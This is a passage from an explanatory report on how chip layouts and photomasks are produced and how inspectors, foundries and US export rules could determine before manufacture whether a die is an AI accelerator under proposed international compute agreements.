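# Inspecting chip designs and photomasks before manufacture to verify what kind of chip is being made

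## What is fixed at tape-out, and what are the design file and the masks?

A modern chip is a small piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors and the metal wiring between them. Most companies that design advanced chips, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, own no chip factory. They send the finished design to a foundry, a company such as TSMC in Taiwan that manufactures chips for its customers. The industry calls this handover tape-out because design files were once sent on magnetic tape. The foundry turns the file into photomasks (masks), plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects these patterns one after another onto wafers, silicon discs that the foundry's partners later cut into individual dies.

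AI accelerators, the chips that do the matrix arithmetic behind AI models, are made in the same foundries as phone processors, so a government could not limit their production by counting wafers. Someone would have to establish what kind of chip each wafer carries. The circuits that determine this are final at tape-out, before any wafer is made.

### From circuit description to layout

Engineers begin a chip design by writing register-transfer-level code, which describes how data move between the chip's registers on each clock cycle. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, estimate that in most large chips only 20 to 30 percent of this code is the company's own work. The company licenses the rest as blocks, such as processor cores from Arm or memory controllers from Synopsys. Hoag (2024), in *Left of Fab*, describes the same mixture. A finished design therefore usually contains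 the trade secrets of several firms. Checking that the code does what it should can take up to 70 percent of the effort in a project that runs for years.

Synthesis software next translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. The software picks the components from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits supplied by the foundry or a specialist vendor. The library for TSMC's 2-nanometre process has tens of thousands of cells.

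A netlist has no geometry. Place-and-route software adds it by giving every cell a position on the die and drawing the wires, which in a high-performance AI processor run through as many as 19 layers of metal. For this the designer needs the foundry's process design kit, a package of geometric rules and electrical models. Foundries release the kit only under non-disclosure agreements, and even their closest customers never see the manufacturing recipe behind it.

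Up to this point, only the designer has the design files, unless it has hired another firm to help. Some companies write the code and leave the physical design to a service firm such as Broadcom, which may also contribute its own interface circuits. The service firm then has the netlist and layout too, and may be the one that deals with the foundry.

Before the handover, the designer runs sign-off checks. One tests the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, whose manual can exceed 1,000 pages. Another extracts a netlist from the finished shapes and compares it with the one the engineers started from. The shapes evidently contain enough information to recover the circuit's connections, at least for someone who also has the foundry's design kit.

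### What the layout file contains

The file sent to the foundry is a drawing. The foundry doesn't need code from the customer or an explanation of what any circuit is for.

Designers use one of two formats: GDSII, which the company Calma released in 1978, or OASIS, its more compact successor. Hoag thinks OASIS has surpassed GDSII, while Wong and colleagues still call GDSII dominant. The difference hardly matters to an inspector, since standard software converts between the two.

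The basic entry in either format is a polygon, stored as a list of corner coordinates, a layer number, and a second number, called the data type, that distinguishes different uses of the same layer. Designers group related polygons into a cell, which they can place repeatedly by giving its name and a position. Cells can contain other cells. To lay out an on-chip memory, a designer draws the circuit for one bit once and then specifies an array of, for example, 1,024 by 1,024 copies, which takes one short entry in the file. This reuse allows a drawing of tens of billions of transistors to fit into several gigabytes.

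### Why the mask shapes differ from the layout

The foundry alters these shapes before putting them on masks. Design & Reuse's *Mebes Data Verification*, an older article by three engineers at the chipmaker Freescale, describes the first stage of mask data preparation. The preparation team merges some drawn layers and subtracts others to make the pattern for each mask. In the engineers' template, a single metal mask uses ten combinations of layer number and data type, so layers in the file need not correspond one to one with masks. The team also resizes certain shapes and magnifies the whole pattern fourfold, because the lithography machine shrinks the mask image to a quarter of its size when projecting it onto the wafer.

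Optical proximity correction alters the shapes far more. Chipmakers still print most layers of an advanced chip with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light, and many of the features on those layers are much smaller than that. Light spreads when it passes through such small openings, so corners come out round and lines short. Correction software compensates in advance by moving edges on the mask, thickening corners and adding assist features, which are bars too thin to print that help neighbouring shapes print well.

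Inverse lithography goes further by starting from the image the foundry wants on the wafer and calculating backwards to a mask that would produce it. According to Semiconductor Technology from A to Z's *Mask technology*, the resulting curved contours bear no resemblance to any drawn pattern. The calculation needs large computer clusters and takes considerably longer than writing the mask. Manufacturers still use the method selectively. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 panel discussion, Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron said that they apply curved shapes mainly to particularly complex areas.

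Correction also makes the files larger. Two copies of the same memory cell need different corrections if their neighbours differ, so the software can often no longer store the cell once and repeat it. Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask software company D2S, mentioned 5-terabyte files on the panel, about a thousand times the size of a layout of a few gigabytes. Anyone matching a mask to its layout file has to repeat the correction or remove it.

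The foundry therefore holds both the customer's layout and the mask data. How much of the mask data the customer sees seems to vary. At Freescale, the design team received the mask data back, compared it with the layout and approved it before anyone made a mask. One reason for the check was that, after several releases of the same design, the preparation team might have picked up the wrong file. But *Fabrication, packaging, and final product*, a guide for chip designers from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says the designer normally has little or no view of what happens after sending the file.

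### Making the masks

To make an ordinary mask, a mask shop coats a glass plate with chrome and an electron-sensitive resist, writes the pattern into the resist with electron beams, and etches away the unneeded chrome. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest layers with light of 13.5 nanometres. Because every material absorbs this light, an EUV mask is a mirror made of about forty pairs of molybdenum and silicon films, with the pattern in an absorbing layer on top.

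Fujimura says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Big Changes Ahead For Photomask Technology* that multi-beam machines now write almost all EUV masks. The machines steer several hundred thousand beams at once and finish a mask in a few hours, whether its shapes are straight or curved, so writing is no longer the slow part of making a mask.

Inspection and repair take longer. Photronics, an American mask maker, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2025) that it inspects each mask for defects and for conformity with the customer's design data, makes any repairs, cleans the mask, fits a protective membrane if the mask needs one, and inspects it again. Harry Levinson, a lithographer on the Semiconductor Engineering panel, called this cycle the biggest bottleneck between a design and its masks. Photronics typically ships one day to three weeks after receiving an order, though the backlog for some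 products can reach two or three months. An industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2019 found an average turnaround of 11 days for masks at process generations, or nodes, from 7 to just under 11 nanometres, though EUV masks take longer.

How many masks a chip needs depends on the node, and the published counts are mostly outside estimates. Cadence, a maker of design software, points out that TSMC's own chart for its 5-nanometre process gives only relative values, from which it reads off about 75 masks. Other figures for the same process lie close by:

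| Source | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| SemiWiki | 78 | 70 |
| AnandTech | 90–95 | 75–80 |
| TechRadar | – | 81 |

The 81 in TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* is the highest of these counts for 5 nanometres. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* puts the older 16-nanometre process at about 60 masks and estimates that 5 nanometres would have needed more than 110 without EUV, since one EUV exposure replaces several of the older kind. The total is harder to determine for newer nodes. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind *The EDA Primer*, counts about 25 EUV layers in TSMC's first 3-nanometre process, almost double the number at 5 nanometres, but some of those layers replace older exposures and others are additional. Seventy to 100 masks seems a reasonable estimate for a current accelerator die, though the upper part of that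 range is an extrapolation.

A set of advanced masks costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Wong and colleagues. How much that matters depends on how many chips the customer sells. Germain Fenger of Synopsys says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that mask cost matters less for a leading-edge high-performance chip than for a low-margin product. Levinson gives the B-2 bomber as an opposite case. The United States has 19 of them, so new electronics for the whole fleet could require a mask set for 19 chips and some spares.

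The lithography machine also limits the size of a die. Wong and colleagues give the largest field it can expose as 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The pattern on the mask is four times larger in each dimension, so a full field takes up 104 by 132 millimetres of a mask six inches (152 millimetres) square. The newest EUV machines, known as high-NA because their optics gather light over a wider angle, expose only half the field. A full-sized die therefore needs two masks for each layer these machines print, and the foundry must stitch the two images together on the wafer. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC and its partners want a pilot line by 2031 for 12-inch masks, which would make the stitching unnecessary.

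### Who owns the mask shop

Some chipmakers run captive mask shops, which make masks for the chipmaker's own use. Merchant shops, such as Photronics and the Japanese company Tekscend, sell to many customers. Captive shops had 64 percent of the market in 2018, according to SEMI's *Renaissance in the Photomask Market* (2019), though Photronics says work has more recently moved towards merchant shops.

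Chipmakers seem to keep the most advanced mask work in-house. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Outsources Photomasks for the First Time* (2025), citing the Korean press, says Samsung placed its first outside order for masks only in 2025. It sent out only older types for memory chips, where it saw little risk of leaking technology. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key*, Tekscend's chief technology officer concedes that curved inverse lithography also favours chipmakers with their own mask shops, because the people who correct the patterns and the people who make the masks have to work closely together.

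For a leading-edge accelerator, one company probably holds the layout, the mask data and the masks. At older nodes, an outside mask shop often has the mask data too. Photronics, which had about 636 customers in fiscal 2025, receives their circuit designs in confidence. Mask shops also archive the designs they work on, so copies remain after an order is complete.

### The first wafers

Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks, or several weeks less if the customer pays for priority. In their overview of the process, they allow 3 to 4 months for fabrication, so two to four months covers both ranges.

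Wafer processing can start before the mask set is complete. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first several masks within 24 hours of receiving the data, presumably so that the plant can start on the lowest layers while Photronics makes the remaining masks. An inspector who insisted on seeing every mask before the first wafer was started would delay customers who work this way.

### What tape-out settles and what it leaves open

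Tape-out fixes the circuits on the die: how many arithmetic units there are, which number formats they handle, how much memory is placed among them, and what connections lead off the chip. Changing any of these requires new masks. Much of what the buyer eventually gets is still undecided at tape-out.

| Property of the product | When the maker settles it | What can change it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
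| Circuits on the die | Tape-out | A new tape-out, usually with a full new mask set |
| Small fixes to the wiring | Tape-out | A few new masks for the metal layers |
| Which units work | Testing of finished dies | Fuses that switch units off |
| Clock speed | Testing and sorting by speed | Product settings, within what the silicon can bear |
| Firmware | Before and after the first silicon | Updates |
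| Number of dies and memory stacks in the package | Packaging | A different package for the same die |

Many large dies have manufacturing defects, so makers routinely disable the defective units and sell the die as a slower product. Nvidia almost never sells a graphics processor with all its units enabled. Makers also sort dies by the clock speed they can sustain, so one layout can become several products with different speeds and prices.

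This matters for any rule based on performance. A hypothetical die with 100 arithmetic units, each performing 10,000 operations per clock cycle, reaches 2,000 trillion operations per second at 2 gigahertz. If these are 8-bit operations, its total processing performance, the measure in US export controls that multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length, is 16,000. Switching off ten units reduces this to 14,400, and also lowering the clock speed to 1.5 gigahertz reduces it to 10,800, all with the same masks. The layout sets a firm upper limit on the number of units but a less firm one on clock speed, which depends on the slowest signal path in the design. A path that takes 0.2 nanoseconds allows at most 5 gigahertz, but voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation all change that delay.

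Most chips are taped out more than once. Engineers call the first version of a chip A0, and Wong and colleagues say that it rarely goes into production. A minor revision typically changes a few metal masks, sometimes to connect spare cells that the designers left on the die for this purpose. A major revision goes back through design and verification and usually needs a new set of masks. The foundry may therefore mass-produce a different version from the one it first received.

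Packaging makes a product differ even more from any single layout. AMD's MI455X accelerator combines 12 logic dies, made on 2- and 3-nanometre processes, with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Each die design in the package has its own layout file and masks. A die can use high-bandwidth memory only if it, or another die it connects to, has the necessary interface circuits, which appear in that die's layout. The number of memory stacks in the finished product is decided at the packaging stage.

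## Who has proposed checking chip designs before manufacture, and what would the check be for?

The idea of checking chip designs comes mainly from researchers who study how governments could verify an international agreement on AI. Most of them want to limit the computing power available for training AI models, which requires knowing where existing chips are and where new ones go. They list many possible measures and usually give chip factories only a paragraph or a table row.

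In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found inspections of chip factories in three: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2024), and a 2025 paper by Harack and colleagues. Two other proposals include caps on chip production: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). The count of three is slightly low, since Al Ramiah and colleagues mention factory visits when they discuss chipmaking supplies. Both proposals with caps would also track new chips, which requires a way to know which chips to track.

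The authors overlap a good deal. Aaron Scher and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, each worked on several of these papers. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of the eight proposals in the comparison, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. So agreement between the papers is weak evidence that outsiders have examined an idea and found it sound.

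A government might want to inspect a chip design for three reasons. The first is to identify the type of chip and so learn whether a limit on AI accelerators applies. The second is to confirm that the chip has a feature the agreement requires, such as a circuit that reports the chip's location or disables the chip without a valid licence. The third is to check that the design has no backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let someone defeat that feature.

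These checks require different work from a reviewer. To establish a chip's type, the reviewer has to compare an unfamiliar design with a legal definition. To confirm a required feature, the reviewer can work from its specification. To find a backdoor, the reviewer has to search without knowing in advance what it looks like. A production limit depends on identifying the type of chip, but the proposals go into much more detail about features and backdoors.

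### Confirming a required feature

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagines a treaty that would require states to ensure that advanced AI chips have certain features, including a unique identifier. States would also report the chips' locations and technical specifications. Inspectors would check random chips for tampering at data centres and storage sites, including some chips soon after production.

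Baker also considers inspecting the chipmaking machines to verify that they build the feature in from the start. He expects this to be harder, more disruptive and possibly worse for protecting secrets. His paper includes "design information verification", but he takes the term from nuclear inspections, where it means checking a building's layout for things like secret rooms.

Wasil and colleagues suggest a somewhat earlier check, in which inspectors could sample chips midway through production to see whether they have the required mechanisms. By then the foundry has already made the masks and started processing wafers.

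Sampling can require many inspections. If a violation needs M non-compliant chips among N chips in total, inspectors must examine roughly log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N) chips to have a probability p of finding at least one. Baker deliberately assumes a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation that needs 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year, or about 580,000 if 10,000 chips were enough for a violation.

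Those numbers make sense for tampering, which can affect some chips and not others. But if the designers left the feature out, every die printed with that mask set lacks it, and a reviewer could find the omission in a single layout. Checking designs would therefore be a much easier way to catch this violation, though it wouldn't help against someone who disables the feature later.

There is not yet much for a design check to look for. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of verifying governance features in new chips as low, a rating reserved for measures that lack working prototypes and have important parts still undefined. It rates inspections of chip factories as medium, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice.

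### Excluding backdoors

Scher and Thiergart come closest to proposing a review of designs before manufacture. Their table of measures includes "Evaluation of chip designs and testing of chips in development". International inspectors would check that nobody had built a way around the governance features into a design, then test a few randomly selected chips to confirm that they implement the intended design. They might repeat these tests throughout development. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a small group of experts from each country, working under strong information security so that design secrets don't leak.

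This entry applies only if the agreement relies on features built into the chips. It doesn't cover how to decide whether a chip is an AI accelerator. The reviewers would already know that, because the accelerator's designer would be showing them how the chip complies.

The opponent in this scenario is a government that may be willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips to report on their own use. A reviewer with the complete layout could still miss a weakness that a capable intelligence agency had planted.

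Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a small security processor beside each AI chip to verify or restrict what the chip does. They warn that a review of the finished design could miss a deliberate weakness, citing long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards on purpose. They think a detailed international review could probably address this concern if the designers had to justify every choice, but that suspicious states might insist on designing the processor together from scratch. Another option is to use two processors from rival blocs and lock the device whenever their outputs differ.

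Aarne and Petrie also have the most detailed plan for overseeing production. Inspectors would be present at the factory, the manufacturing equipment might accept only the approved design, and an independent party would test every security processor. About one in every thousand finished devices would go through extensive testing, and at least some of these would be compared under a microscope with the expected design.

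If n devices are compromised and inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63 percent chance if 1,000 devices are compromised, but less than 10 percent if 100 are. Inspectors' tests must also detect the flaw in the device they pick.

Aarne and Petrie wrote this plan mainly for a small processor with a single standard design, preferably open source, that every party has already examined. The plan is less suited to the accelerator beside that processor, because the accelerator's design is a commercial secret and its maker replaces it every year or two. Inspectors can use imaging to check that a die matches a known design, but not to learn what an unfamiliar design is for.

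### Establishing the type of chip

Wasil and colleagues say that factory inspections could determine the "quantity and nature" of the chips. Inspectors who found EUV lithography machines would know what kinds of chips the site could make, and the floor area and number of machines would limit how many. This is useful for finding an advanced factory, but the same machines also print phone processors. The evasion technique they consider for factory inspections is hiding manufacturing capacity, and they don't discuss a company giving a false description of a chip at a declared factory.

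Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to check that a factory's production lines aren't making "unregistered AI-relevant chips", but they don't describe how an inspector would recognise one. They leave the definition of "AI-relevant" to negotiation and offer the US export rules as a starting point. For simplicity, Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in those rules: total performance, performance density, and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres, the last of which can't be determined from the chip's layout.

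Barnett and colleagues give "only manufacturing authorized chip designs" as an example of what factory inspections could verify. This is the wording that best fits a check at tape-out, since someone has to authorise a design before the foundry starts making it. But it is a single phrase in a list of measures, and Barnett and colleagues don't say who would authorise designs or on what grounds.

Some authors expect AI chips to be easy to recognise. According to notes on a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, current AI chips stand out for their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also raises the possibility of inferring a chip's performance from its design. At tape-out, a reviewer could see the matrix circuits but at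 most the memory interface. The notes also acknowledge that chip designs will change. A production limit would give designers a reason to disguise accelerators, which they don't have today.

An agreement might need an even finer distinction, between chips for training AI models and chips for inference, which means running finished models. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would be efficient at inference but poor at training. They think people could probably repurpose many existing inference chips for training, so a chip of this kind would need a design that makes training particularly inefficient. If a production limit exempted such chips, the reviewer would have to judge how well a chip could train models, whatever its designer says it is for.

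Some agreements could be verified without identifying the type of chip before manufacture. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on producing new cutting-edge chips, which they think rival states could easily verify. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a factory has shut down. If the moratorium covers every chip from the most advanced factories, inspectors don't have to distinguish accelerators from phone processors, but production of new phone processors also stops. According to the notes on the draft treaty, a ban on AI chips alone would still require checks that the remaining factories make only other kinds.

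Scher and colleagues would allow AI chip production to continue but require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators to keep them in a monitored facility. Applying that limit requires comparing each new chip with an H100, but this can be done after the chip is made. The case for checking designs at tape-out is strongest when a government wants to limit the number of accelerators while the same foundries keep making other chips.

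### Tracking masks without reading them

In these proposals, masks are controlled goods. Al Ramiah and colleagues would put EUV masks, and their blank plates and protective membranes, on a register of critical components. Transfer records, audits, and labels such as barcodes or radio tags would show where each item went. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists photomasks among the supplies to control, along with lithography machines and silicon wafers.

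A register of EUV masks is meant to prevent secret chip production. A barcode identifies each plate, so nobody has to look at the pattern on it. Tracking could still support a review of designs, because an inspector who has approved one mask set needs to know that no other set is in use. EUV masks make up only part of a set, but the foundry can't finish the chip without them. A chip that uses only older lithography would not appear in the register. Where a chipmaker has its own mask shop, there may be no sale or shipment between companies to record.

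Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a second register, in which chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs and customs documents. To define a high-performance AI chip, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest benchmarks such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware runs standard AI tasks. These work for a finished chip, but at tape-out, when the design is sent for manufacture, they could only be run on a simulation, probably the customer's own.

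### What a procedure would have to specify

None of these proposals appears to include a procedure for checking layouts or masks to determine what type of chip a foundry is about to make. Writing such a procedure would take more than a legal definition of an accelerator.

The reviewers could be Scher and Thiergart's small group of national experts or the staff of an international body, which Aarne and Petrie suggest for overseeing production. Either way, people from rival countries might see a company's most valuable design. The foundry already has the layout and could classify it without showing it to anyone else, but it would be deciding whether to turn away its own customers. A neutral third party, or a method of checking the design without revealing it, might avoid both problems.

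The procedure would also need a starting point and a deadline. If the review begins when the layout reaches the foundry and ends before anyone makes masks, a customer whose design fails doesn't have to pay for a mask set. The rules would have to specify whether reviewers check the layout or the mask data, and which revisions need another review. Exempting every small wiring change seems risky, since a designer could leave useful circuits unconnected in the reviewed version and connect them afterward. For a product with several dies, the rules would need a way to add up the results.

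After approving a design, the reviewer has to keep a record to compare with the masks or chips later. A copy of the whole layout would be a valuable target for theft. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, would be much safer to keep, but it can only show whether two files are identical. An inspector examining a finished die under a microscope would need the layout itself, so someone would have to store it securely.

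Finally, the procedure has to cover cases where a customer refuses to show a design or a reviewer refuses to approve one. The penalties in existing proposals are for larger violations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would respond to undeclared transfers of components with export controls, sanctions or loss of access to further supplies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory that nobody can track. Closing a factory would be far too severe a response to a dispute over one layout.

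A production limit allows a milder response than a ban. If the reviewer decides that a chip is an accelerator, the foundry can still make it and count it against the permitted total. The same rule could apply to any design that a customer refuses to show, which would give makers of non-accelerator chips a reason to cooperate. Customers would also need a way to appeal and get a decision before the chip is out of date.

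## How do foundries and export rules decide today whether a die is an AI chip?

US export controls provide the closest thing to a working test. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to send AI chips above a certain performance to China and some other countries. TSMC and Samsung have to comply because they make their chips with American technology, and the United States regulates chips made that way.

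A foundry already has to judge whether a die it makes for a customer is a controlled AI chip. The legal definition depends on computing speed and silicon area, and a foundry can't easily verify the speed. Since January 2025, foundries have relied mainly on who designed the chip and roughly how many transistors the finished product will contain. Both are easier to check, and checking them doesn't require studying the layout.

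### Speed and density

BIS lists advanced processors under the code 3A090 and adopted its present measures for them in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and matrix arithmetic consists mostly of these steps. The factor of two is there because chipmakers usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Their published speeds already include this factor, so multiplying those speeds by the bit length is enough. If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts.

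Nvidia gives a speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the fastest version of its H100, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed about twice as high, but the chip reaches it only by skipping zeros in suitable data, and BIS doesn't count the higher speed.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors count, meaning the three-dimensional kind that foundries use at about 16 nanometres and below. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Together the two measures define two categories of controlled chip:

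| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the first row. Below a TPP of 4,800, the maker's intentions matter too, because BIS exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres. These thresholds still seem to be in force, because the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which summarises the latest amendment, mentions no change to them.

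That amendment, from November 2026, also uses TPP to limit remote access. Chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP per H100, close to the figure above.

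Export rules determine separately whether a chip is controlled and whether its maker can get a licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Similarly, a government that limits production could keep the same definition of an accelerator for years while changing how many it allows.

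These figures describe the finished product. The H100's die has 144 large processing blocks, but Nvidia enables 132 of them in the fastest version. Someone working from the layout alone would therefore calculate a TPP of about 17,300 at the same clock speed.

Designers can also lower performance density by adding silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 falls outside both categories if its logic dies cover more than 719 square millimetres. This is expensive, because the chip needs nearly as much silicon as an H100 but has only about a seventh of the speed.

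### The dies that reached Huawei

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a warning sign called Red Flag 19. If a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should treat it as probably controlled, whatever performance the customer claimed. The foundry then had to investigate and, if doubts remained, ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

A serious failure of the system came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, found that TSMC had made a key compute die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators. The United States had restricted chip supplies to Huawei since 2020.

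In a letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) said that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Citing SemiAnalysis, the committee puts the value of the wafers at roughly $500 million and the number of dies in the "millions". These estimates aren't findings of an official investigation, but they are at least consistent with each other. Assuming a wafer cost $10,000 and yielded 60 usable dies, $500 million would buy 3 million dies.

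What TSMC knew is less clear. The committee's account suggests that Sophgo deceived the foundry, since Chinese companies and their fronts could "simply lie" about a chip's specifications and its final user. Whether TSMC should have noticed anyway remains an open question. It had the layout and had made an earlier Ascend processor for Huawei before the restrictions. If Huawei had reused parts of that design, comparing the new layout with TSMC's archive might have shown a resemblance. There is no public evidence that anyone made this comparison or that any rule required it.

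According to Tweakers' *Reuters*, a Dutch technology site's summary of the news agency's reporting, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo as soon as the case became public, and the US government later put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. The agency's sources expected TSMC to be fined $1 billion or more. That amount makes sense if BIS seeks the maximum penalty, which is twice the value of the transaction according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026), a report on another export case. For a $500 million transaction, the maximum would be $1 billion. In August 2026, almost two years after the discovery, the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as potential.

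A teardown of a finished Huawei product exposed the diversion, but by then TSMC had been making the dies for a year or more, and they could hardly be recovered. A check at tape-out could have caught the diversion before the first wafer was made, but only if the inspector had known what to look for.

### What a foundry must now presume

BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. It took effect on 16 January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the end of that month.

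BIS admitted several weaknesses in its earlier approach when it explained the rule. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance thresholds, and Red Flag 19 gave foundries no guidance on those chips. A customer could also order a die just below the line and have another company package it into a more powerful product. A foundry that delivers bare dies doesn't see that product or the memory that goes into it.

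BIS also considered the design file, but said that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's file and that judging performance from such a file can be difficult. It therefore chose measures it thought companies could verify. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

The rule works in this order:

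1. The foundry checks whether the die is a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors.
2. If it is, the foundry must presume that the die belongs in category 3A090.a and that its maker designed or markets it for data centres.
3. The foundry looks for one of three ways to overcome the presumption.
4. If none applies, the foundry must treat the die as a controlled data-centre chip, with all the licence requirements that follow.

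Under the presumption, a foundry needs a reason to accept a customer's description of a chip, whereas before it could accept the description unless it had a reason to doubt it.

One way to overcome the presumption depends on who designed the chip. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Qualcomm. If one of them attests to a chip's TPP and performance density, the foundry can rely on that. Other companies could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, had no parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. From 13 April 2026, a company could hold this status only after applying for approval, and only for 180 days from its application.

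The foundry can also overcome the presumption by doing the packaging itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028.

An approved packaging company can make the same attestation instead. BIS initially listed 24, including TSMC and Samsung, which also package chips. The transistor count covers all the dies in the package, so a designer can't get below the threshold by splitting a processor into four dies and packaging them together.

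The rule applies when a foundry or packager wants to export a die or transfer it to someone else, not at tape-out. An attestation about the finished package can come months after the foundry has made the masks. A foundry would presumably still ask about the designer and the packaging before accepting the order, because otherwise it might make wafers it can't deliver.

### Where the 30-billion line falls

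BIS defines a die's approximate transistor count as its area multiplied by the number of transistors per square millimetre that the manufacturing process can achieve, so nobody has to count the transistors. If there are several dies, the foundry or packager adds up the results.

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre on average. At that density, a die with 30 billion transistors would measure about 305 square millimetres, a little more than a third of the H100's area.

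The rule's formula gives a smaller area because it uses the density that the process can achieve. Real chips have a lower average density because of their memory, wiring and interface circuits. If the achievable density were 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the threshold would be 214 square millimetres, and the H100's approximate count would be 114 billion instead of 80 billion. Using the achievable density is cautious, and it makes the calculation hard to manipulate because a designer can't reduce the count by spreading the transistors out.

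But transistor count is a poor guide to what a chip does. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. Apple avoids the presumption because it is an approved designer. If a company outside the trusted groups designed a laptop or network chip with as many transistors, it would face the presumption even if the chip were useless for training AI models.

The line can also miss accelerators. An H100 shrunk to 305 square millimetres with the same performance density would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 threshold. At 214 square millimetres its TPP would be about 4,200, but its density of 19.4 would still put it in category 3A090.a if its maker intended it for data centres. In principle, an accelerator with that density needs only 82 square millimetres, and about 8 billion transistors, to reach a TPP of 1,600.

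BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a product below the line is an advanced AI chip. This is plausible for products on the market today, because their makers want as much computing power in one package as they can get. Doing the same work with small chips takes more packages and more connections between them. With an attestation, the foundry no longer has to presume that a die exceeds the performance thresholds, but the legal definition doesn't change, so a small die that does exceed them is still controlled.

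A production limit would give designers more incentive to work around the line. Fewer than three of the 305-square-millimetre chips would match an H100 in raw speed, so if the limit applied only to large chips, designers would have a good reason to accept the inconvenience of using more small ones.

### A rule in doubt, then a stricter one

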